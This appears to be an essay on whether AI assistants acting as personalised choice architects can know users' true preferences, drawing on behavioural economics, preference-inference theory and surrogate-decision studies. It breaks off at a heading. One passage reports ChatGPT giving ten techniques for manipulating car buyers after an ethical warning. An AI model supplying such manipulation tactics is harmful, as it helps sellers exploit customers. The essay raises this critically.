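The economist Avi Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can also move from the centre to individuals. He points out that a chain's headquarters knows a lot about marketing and supply, and that AI could give this knowledge to a café owner, who would then no longer need the chain. He is also wary of drawing sweeping conclusions about Hayek from a model of the firm. For advice to individuals, knowledge moving in this direction may matter more. An assistant can explain a pension or find a cheaper tariff while knowing very little about its user,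 because it is supplying expertise she lacks.

### Where Sunstein expects AI to fail

Sunstein doesn't assume that AI will know enough. An engine that relies on a few cues, such as age and income, would repeat the faults of policies that treat everyone alike. Citing Rizzo and Whitman, he says AI may know too little about a particular person's tastes and values. He also notes evidence that language models share some human biases, so an engine might itself show present bias. He thinks the models may also have biases that nobody has named.

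He also worries that the people who design the engines may want the user's money or time. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating customers into buying an expensive car. The response included an ethical warning, followed by ten techniques, such as showing luxury models first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the price. Current models may respond differently, but he is surely right that someone could build an engine that manipulates its users. He wants legal safeguards against this.

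Better knowledge of the user makes this danger worse. An assistant that has learned that a user breaks her diet at 11:30 at night can use that knowledge to time a reminder about the diet or an attempt to sell her a pizza.

### What a record of conversations could supply

Suppose the dieter has talked to one assistant for three years about her meals, money, work and friends. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, AI models could take in between hundreds of pages and a couple of thousand at once by 2025, so the assistant could probably consult a good part of the record of those conversations. Developers want their models to use such material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI has added guidance on how models should use conversations and memories in judging what people intend and prefer. How much of what Rizzo and Whitman's planner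 doesn't know would the record contain?

A personalised assistant would largely remove the problem of differences between people, because it has only one user. With a new user, it would have to rely on what similar people tend to want, which Stango and Zinman's results suggest is a poor guide to her biases. The advantage comes from having a long record of the user, so an assistant that forgets its users doesn't have it.

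The record could also include most of the self-debiasing that a planner can't see. If the dieter allows herself one takeaway a week, she can tell the assistant, and the assistant can ask if it is unsure. She will leave out some habits, such as taking a route home that avoids the bakery, because she doesn't think of them as rules, but she only has to mention each one once.

Counteracting behaviour is harder to detect, because it may happen where the assistant can't see it. An assistant that orders all her groceries could notice that she started buying biscuits when she gave up soda. If she consults it only about dinner, it would know about the biscuits only if she told it, and she might not think them worth mentioning. The record would supply part of the answer, and a larger part the more of her daily life the assistant helps with.

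The assistant could measure some biases quite well from the record. If she estimated that her last ten projects would take 100 days in total and they took 150, it can warn her that the next one will probably take 50% longer than she thinks. It can do this because each project has a finishing date to compare with her estimate. But to measure her present bias about food, the assistant would need to know how much weight she ought to give to her future health, and it can't learn that from a list of what she ate.

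Interactions between biases might matter less to an assistant than to a planner. If a user's overconfidence offset her present bias, an assistant could notice that she was finishing worthwhile work and was glad of it, and leave both biases alone. For choices she makes often, it could try one change at a time, perhaps giving her more realistic estimates for a month and checking whether she took on too little. But people don't choose careers or operations often enough for such tests, so this evidence would help mainly with small, frequent decisions.

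The assistant could not learn in advance from the user's old conversations how its help would affect her self-regulation. If it starts reminding her about her diet, she may stop keeping track herself. The old conversations date from before she had such help, and the new ones will show how she manages with it. To find out how well she would now manage alone, the assistant would have to stop helping for a while.

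That leaves true preferences, on which everything else depends. Where she has a settled preference, three years of conversation should reveal a lot about it, because the assistant would have heard her regrets in several moods and settings. But if she has no settled view on how to trade pleasure against health, a longer record will only contain more examples of her changing her mind. A good assistant would considerably weaken Rizzo and Whitman's objection, which is about what a planner can find out. More data doesn't answer Infante and colleagues' objection that there may be nothing to find.

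### What developers ask of their models

AI developers now write standards for their models that resemble Thaler and Sunstein's. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover. It says models should serve what people value, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it.

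*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes guidance on what a model should do when it suspects that a user's instructions are a mistake. According to the passage, a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they didn't anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The model should therefore consider how a user might respond to information she lacks, consequences she has overlooked or a chance to think again. She might, for example, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this with her, but must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision "as a decision the user has already made".

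This approach defers to the first of the three judgements the dieter might make about her pizza, the one she makes when she orders. The model may predict what she would think if she were calmer or better informed, but it uses that prediction only to decide what to mention. If it reminds her of the diet and she still wants the pizza, she gets it.

This is a sensible answer to part of the knowledge problem, because a wrong guess wastes only a sentence of her time. It helps less with deciding when to speak. Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have such obvious answers that they teach a model little about difficult cases. The angry email seems open to that complaint, since few people are glad they sent one. The pizza example seems less obvious, because plenty of people are glad they ate one.

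OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, published in March 2026, also explains why the company doesn't simply tell its models to do good. It says benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but the company doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people. Sugden gave Sunstein much the same advice about choice architects.

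Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, appeals to reflection more directly. It accepts that people will rely on Claude for some things, such as writing code they don't want to learn to write, as long as they would endorse that reliance on reflection. The word "would", much like "as judged by themselves", could refer to either of the other two judgements. If reflection means a night's sleep, the standard is the user's own calm judgement, which Claude could ask her for on Friday morning. If it means thinking with all the facts and without error, the standard is a latent preference.

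Sunstein uses the idealised judgement more explicitly. He imagines a choice engine with a simple version and a detailed one, and suggests it could give each user the version the AI thinks she would pick if she were informed and unbiased.

### Who decides what counts as a bias

McCord objects that somebody has to decide what counts as a bias before an engine can work out what a person would choose without it. A woman who turns down overtime may be putting off saving for her old age, or she may like her evenings. McCord says the engine necessarily makes this decision. The woman believes she is getting closer to what she really wants, when she is only getting closer to the engine's model of her.

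Sunstein's discussion of present bias lends some support to this. He describes John, who cares little about what happens to him next year because he thinks of next year's John as a different person. Calling this a bias assumes that rational people care about all their future selves. Sunstein openly accepts that assumption, and most people probably would too. But it's a philosophical position, and someone would still have to supply it to an engine that had read every message John ever wrote.

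"Necessarily" is too strong, though, because the dieter can tell her assistant that a pizza after a long shift doesn't count as a lapse. A designer could also decide in advance what counts as one, and so could a legislature, since Sunstein imagines laws that require some choice engines. McCord is right that a user who never raises the subject will get someone else's definition.

McCord also thinks Sunstein has read Mill too narrowly. Sunstein himself remarks that the words of *On Liberty* are epistemic "but the music is romantic". In the passages McCord has in mind, Mill compares judgement to a muscle that grows with use. Someone who accepts an engine's choice of car may get a better car, but she doesn't practise weighing comfort against cost. After ten years of this, she could still refuse a recommendation, but she might no longer have much basis for doing so.

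As evidence, McCord cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high-school students. Those who used ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice assignments but 17 percent lower on exams taken without it. So people can fail to learn a skill when a chatbot does the exercises for them. However, a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The exams also tested whether students could solve problems, which is different from whether car buyers know what they want. Mill's claim that mental faculties strengthen with use, as muscles do, may be as hard to demonstrate as the gains from practising self-control.

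McCord has a stronger argument, about Hayek's idea of local knowledge. He says people create this knowledge by making choices and living with the results, so it isn't already there for someone to collect. Someone looking for her first flat might tell her assistant that size matters most, then walk into a small flat full of light and change her mind. No record could have contained that preference before the visit, because she didn't have it yet. McCord writes that "AI would have to live your life" to replace your part in this process completely. An assistant could still suggest the viewing. The argument also has little force for choosing an electricity tariff, because overpaying doesn't teach people anything about themselves.

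The philosopher Philipp Koralus agrees that people partly discover their values by making decisions. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), he also asks on whose behalf a choice engine would act. A health agency can put a gruesome picture on a bottle of soda, but he doubts that people would buy an assistant that showed them such pictures. He concludes that personalised versions of many existing nudges make sense only if someone other than the user largely controls the AI. Some gamblers lock themselves out of betting sites, which suggests that some people would buy a fairly harsh assistant. But those gamblers chose the restraint themselves, and Koralus wants users to have that kind of control.

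Koralus's other objection is that personalised nudges leave people with no common experience to discuss. Everyone sees the same cigarette packet, so everyone can argue about whether the picture on it is fair. If an AI nudges each person differently, Koralus says, in the extreme case all they would share is a notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which, like a cookie banner, would be of little use. Personalisation answers the complaint that one nudge can't suit everybody, but it makes nudges much harder for outsiders to check.

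Koralus would rather have assistants behave like good philosophy tutors, who make sure students consider the important questions and then let them reach their own conclusions. In one example, he orders dinner in a hurry from a delivery service. He picks fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and would make the same choice after an hour's thought. If the screen had advertised the day's most popular dishes, he might have worried about missing out and ordered one of those, for a reason he would reject on reflection. On his view, a choice is a person's own if she would still make it after considering the questions that matter to her, whoever asks them.

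This requires the assistant to know less than Sunstein's choice engine, because it doesn't need the user's answers in advance. But it still has to know which questions matter to her, and Koralus acknowledges that asking questions doesn't guarantee that the resulting choice is her own. When the dieter orders her pizza, the assistant could fairly ask about her diet or her fourteen-hour shift, and whether she gets the pizza may depend on which it asks about first.

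## Whether behaviour and talk can reveal true preferences

Three years of conversation would give an assistant far more evidence about its user than any planner has. Suppose it had unlimited evidence and could predict exactly what the dieter would do in every possible situation. Would it then know whether the pizza left her better off, as judged by herself?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to work out people's goals from their actions. Its methods usually assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that if people also make systematic mistakes, and nobody knows in advance which choices are the mistakes, even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't determine what she wants.

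### Goals and ways of pursuing them

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair. Her reward function, R, scores each action in each situation by how well it serves her goals. Her planner, p, is whatever turns those goals into action, including her intelligence, habits and biases. Together they produce her behaviour, π:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the dieter's behaviour, π. Any goals are consistent with π, because they could be paired with a planner that produces π whatever its goals are. Many pairs of planner and goals therefore fit her behaviour equally well.

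| Her goals | How she pursues them |
|---|---|
| None | She acts as she does whatever her goals are |
| To do, at every moment, exactly what she in fact does | Perfectly |
| To avoid, at every moment, doing exactly that | As badly as possible |
| Health and enjoyment, in some sensible balance | Fairly well, with lapses and biases |
| Illness and misery | So badly that she usually ends up healthy and content |

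All five rows predict the same behaviour, so an assistant could predict her choices perfectly and still not know which row is right. But the rows call for very different kinds of help. The assistant should never question an order if she is perfectly rational, and should recommend more pizza if she wants illness and misery.

Nor can the assistant simply play safe. If it can't rule out any goals, then whatever it does, there are goals for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. (Regret here is the gap between what it achieves for her and the best it could have achieved.)

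Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, does not rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a pair, and find that the silly pairs are very simple. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the dieter's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than that information. The pair that treats her as perfectly rational needs little else, because a short instruction turns "what she does" into "what she wants". Armstrong said in a short talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be things like "humans are fully rational".

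A sensible account of the dieter must also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to get details like that right.

This part of the argument is weaker than the theorem, because Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. The shortest program for producing human behaviour could contain something like sensible goals plus errors. That explanation would be complicated, but less so than the alternatives. Even then, simplicity would be little help in ruling out the last row of the table. Reversing both parts of any pair turns the goals into their opposites and makes the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives. The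 two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same. The new pair is about as simple as the old one, since a program that seeks the lowest score needn't be any longer than one that seeks the highest.

Nobody thinks the dieter is trying to be miserable. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observers rule this out with assumptions they bring with them. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

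### Two explanations of one cake

The problem is more serious when both explanations are believable. Suppose eating a cake gives someone 6 units of pleasure immediately and reduces her health by 10 units later. She says no to it a week in advance but eats it when she is at the counter.

She may decline the cake a week ahead but eat it at the counter because of present bias, which makes her give anything later half its proper weight. At the counter, the pleasure counts as 6 and the later harm, properly 10, counts as 5, so she eats. A week ahead, both are in the future and count as 3 and 5, so she declines. Or she may have no such bias, but value the cake at 6 in prospect and 11 when it is in front of her. The harm then counts as 10 both times, so she still declines in advance and eats at the counter.

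| Explanation | A week ahead | At the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | 3 against 5, so she declines | 6 against 5, so she eats |
| Changing appetite | 6 against 10, so she declines | 11 against 10, so she eats |

If she has present bias, eating the cake leaves her 4 units worse off, and a friend should help her decline it. If her appetite has changed, eating it leaves her 1 unit better off, and the friend should leave her alone. Someone with a changing appetite may also have made a mistake by failing to foresee how much she would want the cake, but that mistake would be in the plan. Her choices are also consistent with the 11 being an illusion produced by the sight of icing, which would again be a reason to help her decline.

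Observing more choices would help a little. Someone who gives everything in the future half as much weight should also put off chores and neglect her pension, whereas an appetite for cake needn't affect either. But the second explanation can be extended to cover those choices too, by supposing that whatever is happening now really does matter twice as much to her. Halving the weight of everything in the future produces the same choices as doubling the weight of everything in the present, because only the ratio matters, so no further choices could distinguish her from someone with present bias.

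Economists have had the same difficulty with real snacks. In Read and van Leeuwen's experiment, about 50 percent of choices made a week ahead were for the healthy snack. When the researchers unexpectedly let people choose again on the day, that fell to about 20 percent. Strack and Taubinsky (2021) show in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* that people with consistent preferences could have produced this result, though many economists treat it as a classic case of inconsistent preferences.

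Their example assumes only some uncertainty about appetite. On the day, a person has an 80 percent chance of slightly preferring the unhealthy snack, by 1 unit, and a 20 percent chance of feeling gorged and preferring the healthy one by 5. If she doesn't know which it will be, the healthy snack has the higher expected value, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. Suppose 38 percent of people don't know which snack they will prefer and 62 percent do. All of the first group and a fifth of the second choose the healthy snack in advance, about 50 percent of people in total. On the day, only the gorged 20 percent want it, even though nobody has given in to temptation.

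Strack and Taubinsky also estimated present bias from one pattern of choices about when to do some work, using different assumptions about what people learned and when. A value of 1 means no bias, and lower values mean more present bias. When they kept the same assumption about how quickly effort becomes unpleasant, the estimates ranged from 0.15, an extreme present bias, to 8.17, an extreme bias toward the future.

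They make progress by asking for prices. Suppose that a week ahead, a person would give up $1 of later income to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, she would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack four times out of five, and $5 for the healthy one the rest of the time. On average the healthy snack is then worth only 20 cents more to her, and uncertainty can't explain that shift in her valuations. This works if a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not she is hungry, which is a reasonable assumption for small sums paid much later. An assistant could collect such prices more easily than most experimenters. But they would show only that she values the snack differently when planning than when hungry, and someone would still have to decide which valuation to believe.

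### Ten videos

Online platforms have enormous amounts of data on behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why this data can mislead even a platform that only wants to make its users happy. The paper compares the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl.

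In their model, each user has a considered self and an impulsive self. The considered self decides whether to visit the site. After each video, there is a probability q that it still wants to watch more. But each video also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, which then starts the next one automatically. A video the considered self wants is worth v to it, and the time could have been worth W elsewhere. The average number of videos watched is

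1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the average net benefit to the considered self is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 12 and W is 1. One user has q = 0.9 and p = 0. She watches ten videos on average, wants all of them, and gains 110. Another has q = 0 and p = 0.9. She wants one video, gets stuck watching nine more on average, and gains 11 − 9 = 2. Their session lengths have the same distribution, so no amount of data on session length could distinguish them. If the platform makes its videos a little harder to stop watching, the second user's sessions get longer, and at some point she quits the site altogether.

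Kleinberg and colleagues are fairly optimistic about solving this, because platforms can collect other kinds of evidence. They can ask users how long they had wanted to stay, or check whether people are visiting less often even as their sessions lengthen. They can also insert a break, after which people who still want to watch will carry on and those who were just hooked will probably leave.

These are good ideas, but they work because Kleinberg and colleagues have already decided whose preferences count in their model. They say openly that they treat the considered self's preferences as the person's actual ones. That seems right for someone who has lost an evening to videos she barely remembers. But it is still a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind, and Infante and colleagues would refuse to make it about Joe and his cake.

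### What talking adds

An assistant can ask people about their choices as well as observe them, and the answers often distinguish between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. If the woman at the counter says, "I always regret this, but I can't help it", present bias looks likely. If she says that she hadn't realised how good it would look, and is still glad the next day, her appetite probably changed.

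Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a poker hand shows why reasons are informative. Alice has very strong cards that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been playing as if he has that hand, but she stays in. If she wants money, she must be relying on the odds. But she might be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she is taking his confidence as a sign that he has the winning hand, and she expects to lose. She makes the same move in both cases, though her goals are opposite. Most people would find out which goal she has by asking her, or by watching what she does when she knows what Bob is holding.

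Strictly, the theorem applies to talk too. How Alice would answer any question is part of her behaviour, so some set of odd goals will account for her words as well as her bets. Talk helps because listeners assume that people usually mean what they say and have some insight into themselves. These assumptions are reasonable but sometimes wrong.

People's accounts of their own values can depend on something as trivial as the order of the questions. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles, on which Savage had violated his own theory, and found that people disagreed about which answer was rational. When the researchers argued for one of the answers, some people changed their minds. For those people, an assistant's record of what they considered a mistake would have depended on whether it asked before or after the argument.

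People may also fail to notice that a stated preference isn't theirs. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people chose the better of two AI responses, and the experimenters sometimes swapped the chosen response for the rejected one. Participants detected only 9 percent of the 200 swaps. But they had little reason to care about the texts, and the dieter would surely notice if she were given a salad instead of her pizza. Some of those who missed the swap also gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so their explanations weren't entirely made up.

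A related problem affects the ratings that developers use to train language models. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions about values without having an opinion. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The remaining verdicts may not be the true ones, since a person can be consistent out of habit. But the change suggests that an assistant should give little weight to one answer to a question its user had never considered.

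A person's words and conduct sometimes disagree. A student may say that she wants to learn and then ask for the full solution every time. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats which should prevail as an open question. Observing the student for longer would confirm that she does both, but it would not show which should prevail.

### The assumptions people share

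Despite these problems, people can understand each other. Friends often know when someone has made a mistake by her own standards, and different friends tend to agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and argue that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as an error, since evidence alone couldn't produce the agreement.

If people can read one another because they share assumptions, an assistant might learn to read them too by picking up those assumptions from text, since people have written a great deal that relies on them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest something similar in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They note that a person's decisions may reveal too little about concepts such as health or helpfulness, but that language models appear to learn from text how people use such words. A model can presumably also learn from text that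 forgetting a diet is a mistake and that abandoning one may not be.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recommend a more formal assumption, resource rationality, which treats people as making sensible use of limited time, attention and memory. Someone who orders her usual dish without reading the menu saves effort but will sometimes miss a dish she would have preferred. An observer using this assumption gives more weight to choices that people have thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the result of Armstrong and Mindermann, who had considered similar ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply in practice.

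Assumptions like these do make inference possible, sometimes provably. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still learning how to get what she wants. They assume that her choices improve over time in one of two specified ways, and prove that certain methods of inferring her goals then come with guarantees, while in other cases no guarantee is possible. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes in a review of travel research that choices reveal what people value only relative to assumptions about what they knew and which options they had. Even a choice as simple as paying a toll to save ten minutes doesn't reveal what a driver's time is worth to her if she wrongly believed that the free road was closed.

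Shared assumptions easily rule out the possibility that the dieter wants to be miserable. They are less useful for judging whether she truly wants the cake, because plenty of people have written that sweets are a temptation to resist or that life is too short to refuse them. Resource rationality tends to favour her plan because she had longer to think about it, but thinking longer about a cake a week away doesn't necessarily tell her how much she will enjoy it.

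### Her judgement or everyone's

Where people do agree, an assistant can rely on their agreement to understand the user without putting the common judgement in place of hers. A friend who understands the dieter because they both speak English hasn't replaced her opinions with those of English speakers. Likewise, assuming that people usually mean what they say doesn't limit what she might say. But an assistant that assumes a late pizza is a lapse might be serving the common judgement instead of hers, because it has already decided for her that eating the pizza was a mistake.

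Two users might have identical records. Both made a diet plan on Monday and ordered a pizza on Thursday night, and neither has said anything more about it. One regards the pizza as a failure, and the other thinks an occasional pizza makes a diet bearable. The assistant has to treat them alike, so if it reads the order as a lapse, it will be wrong about one of them. Once they have explained themselves, it can treat them differently, provided that it gives their explanations more weight than what people generally think. Until then, it relies on the common view, which is most likely to harm users with unusual values.

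*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) offers a little evidence on how far models depart from a general view. It tested language models on choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future, but only partly adapted their decisions to different identities and places. The models that reasoned correctly about time also favoured the future when deciding for themselves as AI systems. An assistant with that leaning might be too quick to side with Monday's plan.

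This is weak evidence about assistants that know their users. Developers have since released much stronger models, and a user's identity or country tells a model much less than a long conversation would. Adapting only partly may even have been wise, since Stango and Zinman found that demographic categories are poor predictors of a person's biases. But the result does show that a model can apply its own attitude towards the future, which its user may never have expressed.

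People's assumptions also vary more than the word "common" suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A model trained on text from both groups must use one kind of explanation, the other or a mixture, and the user may not know which.

### Whether preferences are the right target

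Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather not make a person's preferences the target. A preference only ranks one option above another. They think people construct these rankings from their reasons and values in three stages. The dieter might first evaluate the pizza separately for health, comfort and cost, then weigh these against one another as far as she can, and finally decide. An assistant that knows only that she ordered the pizza can infer little about what she would want on holiday. It can infer quite a lot if it also knows that she wanted comfort after a long shift.

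The weighing may also fail to produce a ranking, as with SuperReasoner's cake and fruit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at serious risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. In such cases there may be no ranking for an assistant to infer, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann assume that there are true goals to find.

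Preferences also change. If the dieter changes her mind because she has learned something, an assistant can reasonably serve the better-informed view. But preferences can also drift, or change when someone deliberately takes up a new way of life. The later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no way to choose between them by looking only at preferences.

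They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to work out and agree on. It would still learn what each user wants, but it wouldn't claim to be certain or assume that what she wants in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it would help her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better.

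This is an attractive way to deal with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The common judgement would govern how an assistant helps, and the user would still decide what to eat. An assistant that admits it can't tell present bias from a change of appetite will do less damage than one that picks an explanation and acts on it by hiding the cake.

The proposal doesn't fully solve the problem, though. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a good assistant respects a person's values, which can take priority over her immediate requests. If the dieter values both her health and the comfort of a pizza after fourteen hours at work, her request expresses one of those values. To put her health first, the assistant would have to know that health matters more to her tonight than comfort, and it can't learn that from her order or her diet plan.

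## How well AI systems and people predict what someone wants

An assistant that can't tell whether its user values health above comfort tonight has to guess, as would her friends, her doctor and the cafeteria manager. It only has to guess better than they do to be the better choice architect. Researchers have tested how well both people and AI systems guess what someone wants, but they haven't all tested the same thing.

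Some studies predict what a person will choose, such as whether the dieter will order a pizza. Others predict what she says she prefers, which in a survey may well be to eat healthily. Her own judgement of whether she is better off may depend instead on what she would endorse after thinking the choice over. Researchers can check predictions of her choices against her orders, and predictions of her stated preferences against her survey answers. To check a prediction of what she would endorse on reflection, they would have to give her information and time to think, and then ask her.

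In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) trained a system on votes on Reddit comments instead of ratings, because people may rate what sounds respectable above what they really want. Across 45 communities, the system predicted which of two comments got more approval 46.6 percent more accurately than the language model GPT-4o. But an assistant needs to know what an individual wants, and this system predicts only what a community approves of.

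### Choice architects and their own ideals

In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) asked 303 people in a Cologne laboratory to act as choice architects. Each saw menus of three payment options and decided which ones a later participant, the Chooser, could have. One menu offered €15 in six months; €2 today and €9 in six months; or €4 today and €2 in six months. Taking more money today therefore meant receiving less in total, but the architects gained nothing by preventing this. The architects could also leave every option in place and send the Chooser advice.

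They removed the least patient option 33 percent of the time and the most patient one 5 percent of the time. About 38 percent never removed anything. Those who did remove options mostly believed they were helping.

The architects seem to have disapproved of impatience in general, whether or not present bias caused it. To test whether they wanted to protect Choosers from present bias, Ambuehl and colleagues delayed all the payments in some menus by a week, so that no money was available immediately. The architects imposed slightly more patience in these menus than in the others.

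The architects also chose payments for themselves, and the patient ones imposed the most patience on others. If architects had been trying to save others from mistakes they made themselves, the impatient ones should have imposed the most. Ambuehl and colleagues call what the architects did "ideals-projective" paternalism, in which people push others toward what they themselves think best. Opinions about real policies showed the same pattern, with lighter drinkers more supportive of raising alcohol taxes in somebody else's jurisdiction.

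In part of the experiment, the architects guessed what ten earlier participants had chosen from the full menus, and could earn money for accurate guesses. They tended to assume that other people choose as they do. As a result, patient architects imposed stricter limits than impatient ones, but both groups expected their limits to affect people about equally often. A patient architect may think she is stopping a few careless people when she is stopping many who simply disagree with her.

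The architects were strangers dividing small sums, and they removed options instead of nudging. The projection probably isn't limited to strangers in laboratories. Ambuehl and colleagues cite research in which professional advisers tended to steer clients toward the options they chose for themselves. The architects also responded to information, imposing much more patience on Choosers who described themselves as impatient and unhappy about it than on those who were content to be impatient.

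In two experiments in *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann 2024), Choosers faced a choice between a safe €15 and a lottery worth €16 on average. Choice architects, who could intervene, always knew the lottery's odds, but some Choosers did not. The architects intervened over 60 percent less often when Choosers had full information, as Mill would have wanted.

In one version, Grossmann told the architects what an uninformed Chooser would have picked if he had known the odds. This is about as close as an experiment can get to handing somebody a latent preference, or at least the part of it that depends on information. The architects used what they learned, but they also used their own preference to a similar extent. Grossmann describes an architect's valuation of an option z as

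W(z) = φU(z) + (1 − φ)V(z)

Here U(z) is 1 if the architect prefers z and 0 if she doesn't, V(z) is defined the same way for the Chooser's preference, and φ is the weight the architect gives to her own preference. Grossmann estimates φ at about one third, so when the two disagree, the Chooser's favourite is worth 2/3 to the architect and her own favourite 1/3. An architect who followed the formula exactly would always give the Chooser what he wanted. Real architects often didn't, and the estimated version allows for random variation.

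Architects also favored the safe option more than their own preferences would explain. When the architect and the Chooser both preferred the safe option, the architect imposed it 79.6 percent of the time, but when both preferred the lottery, the architect imposed it only 52.2 percent of the time. Perhaps architects feared being responsible for someone else's loss.

So even an architect who knows what an informed person would choose may not act on it. The same could be true of an assistant, so its developers have to make it learn about its user and also use what it learns.

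In a related experiment in *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), choice architects could make people wait before making a risky decision. They believed that with more time, the average person would take less risk and so come closer to the architects' own ideal. Planners who predict what people would want after more thought may therefore partly be describing their own preferences.

### Relatives who decide for patients

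Strangers in a laboratory are easy for an AI system to beat at predicting what someone wants. Relatives should do better, and researchers have tested them extensively because doctors turn to them when patients can't make their own decisions. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* describes the usual rule, called substituted judgement, which is that the relative should decide as the patient would have done.

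Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient what she wants, so in most studies they ask healthy or at least competent people about imaginary illnesses and ask a relative to predict the answers. These studies therefore measure stated preferences. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives and 151 scenarios, mostly about life-sustaining treatment. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a systematic review that found relatives were 68 percent accurate, and that those chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later collection of results, reports a median accuracy of 71 percent.

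These figures probably overstate how well relatives predict what patients want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs of patients and relatives who considered four imaginary strokes. Relatives agreed with patients 76.5 percent of the time overall, and 96 percent of the time when the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a relative who knew nothing about the patient could have been right 97.5 percent of the time by always saying yes. Relatives identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

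Kappa is a statistical measure of agreement that corrects for matches that would arise by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Across the four scenarios, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that relatives are no more reliable than chance. That fairly describes some of these stroke scenarios, but it is too strong for the 68 percent figure, which covers many kinds of decision.

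Some relatives may not be trying to predict what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study in which 78 percent of relatives, mainly educated white American women, paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that others believed they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside.

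Conversation is supposed to be an assistant's main advantage, but the evidence is mixed on whether it helps relatives predict what a patient wants. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs that the dementia review describes, accuracy was 29 percent higher on average among those who had discussed the patient's preferences, and in a 1997 study relatives predicted better after hearing the patient talk about her values. However, the systematic review that found 68 percent accuracy found no significant benefit from earlier discussions. *I Wish I Knew* suggests that such talks may only make relatives less likely to say they don't know. If so, conversation can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

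Predictions can also be wrong because patients change their minds. Most keep the same wishes over time, but *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* puts the share who change them unpredictably at about 30 percent. A relative who correctly remembers what her mother said three years ago may still be wrong about what her mother wants now, and so may an assistant with a perfect record of the conversation.

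### Simulated individuals

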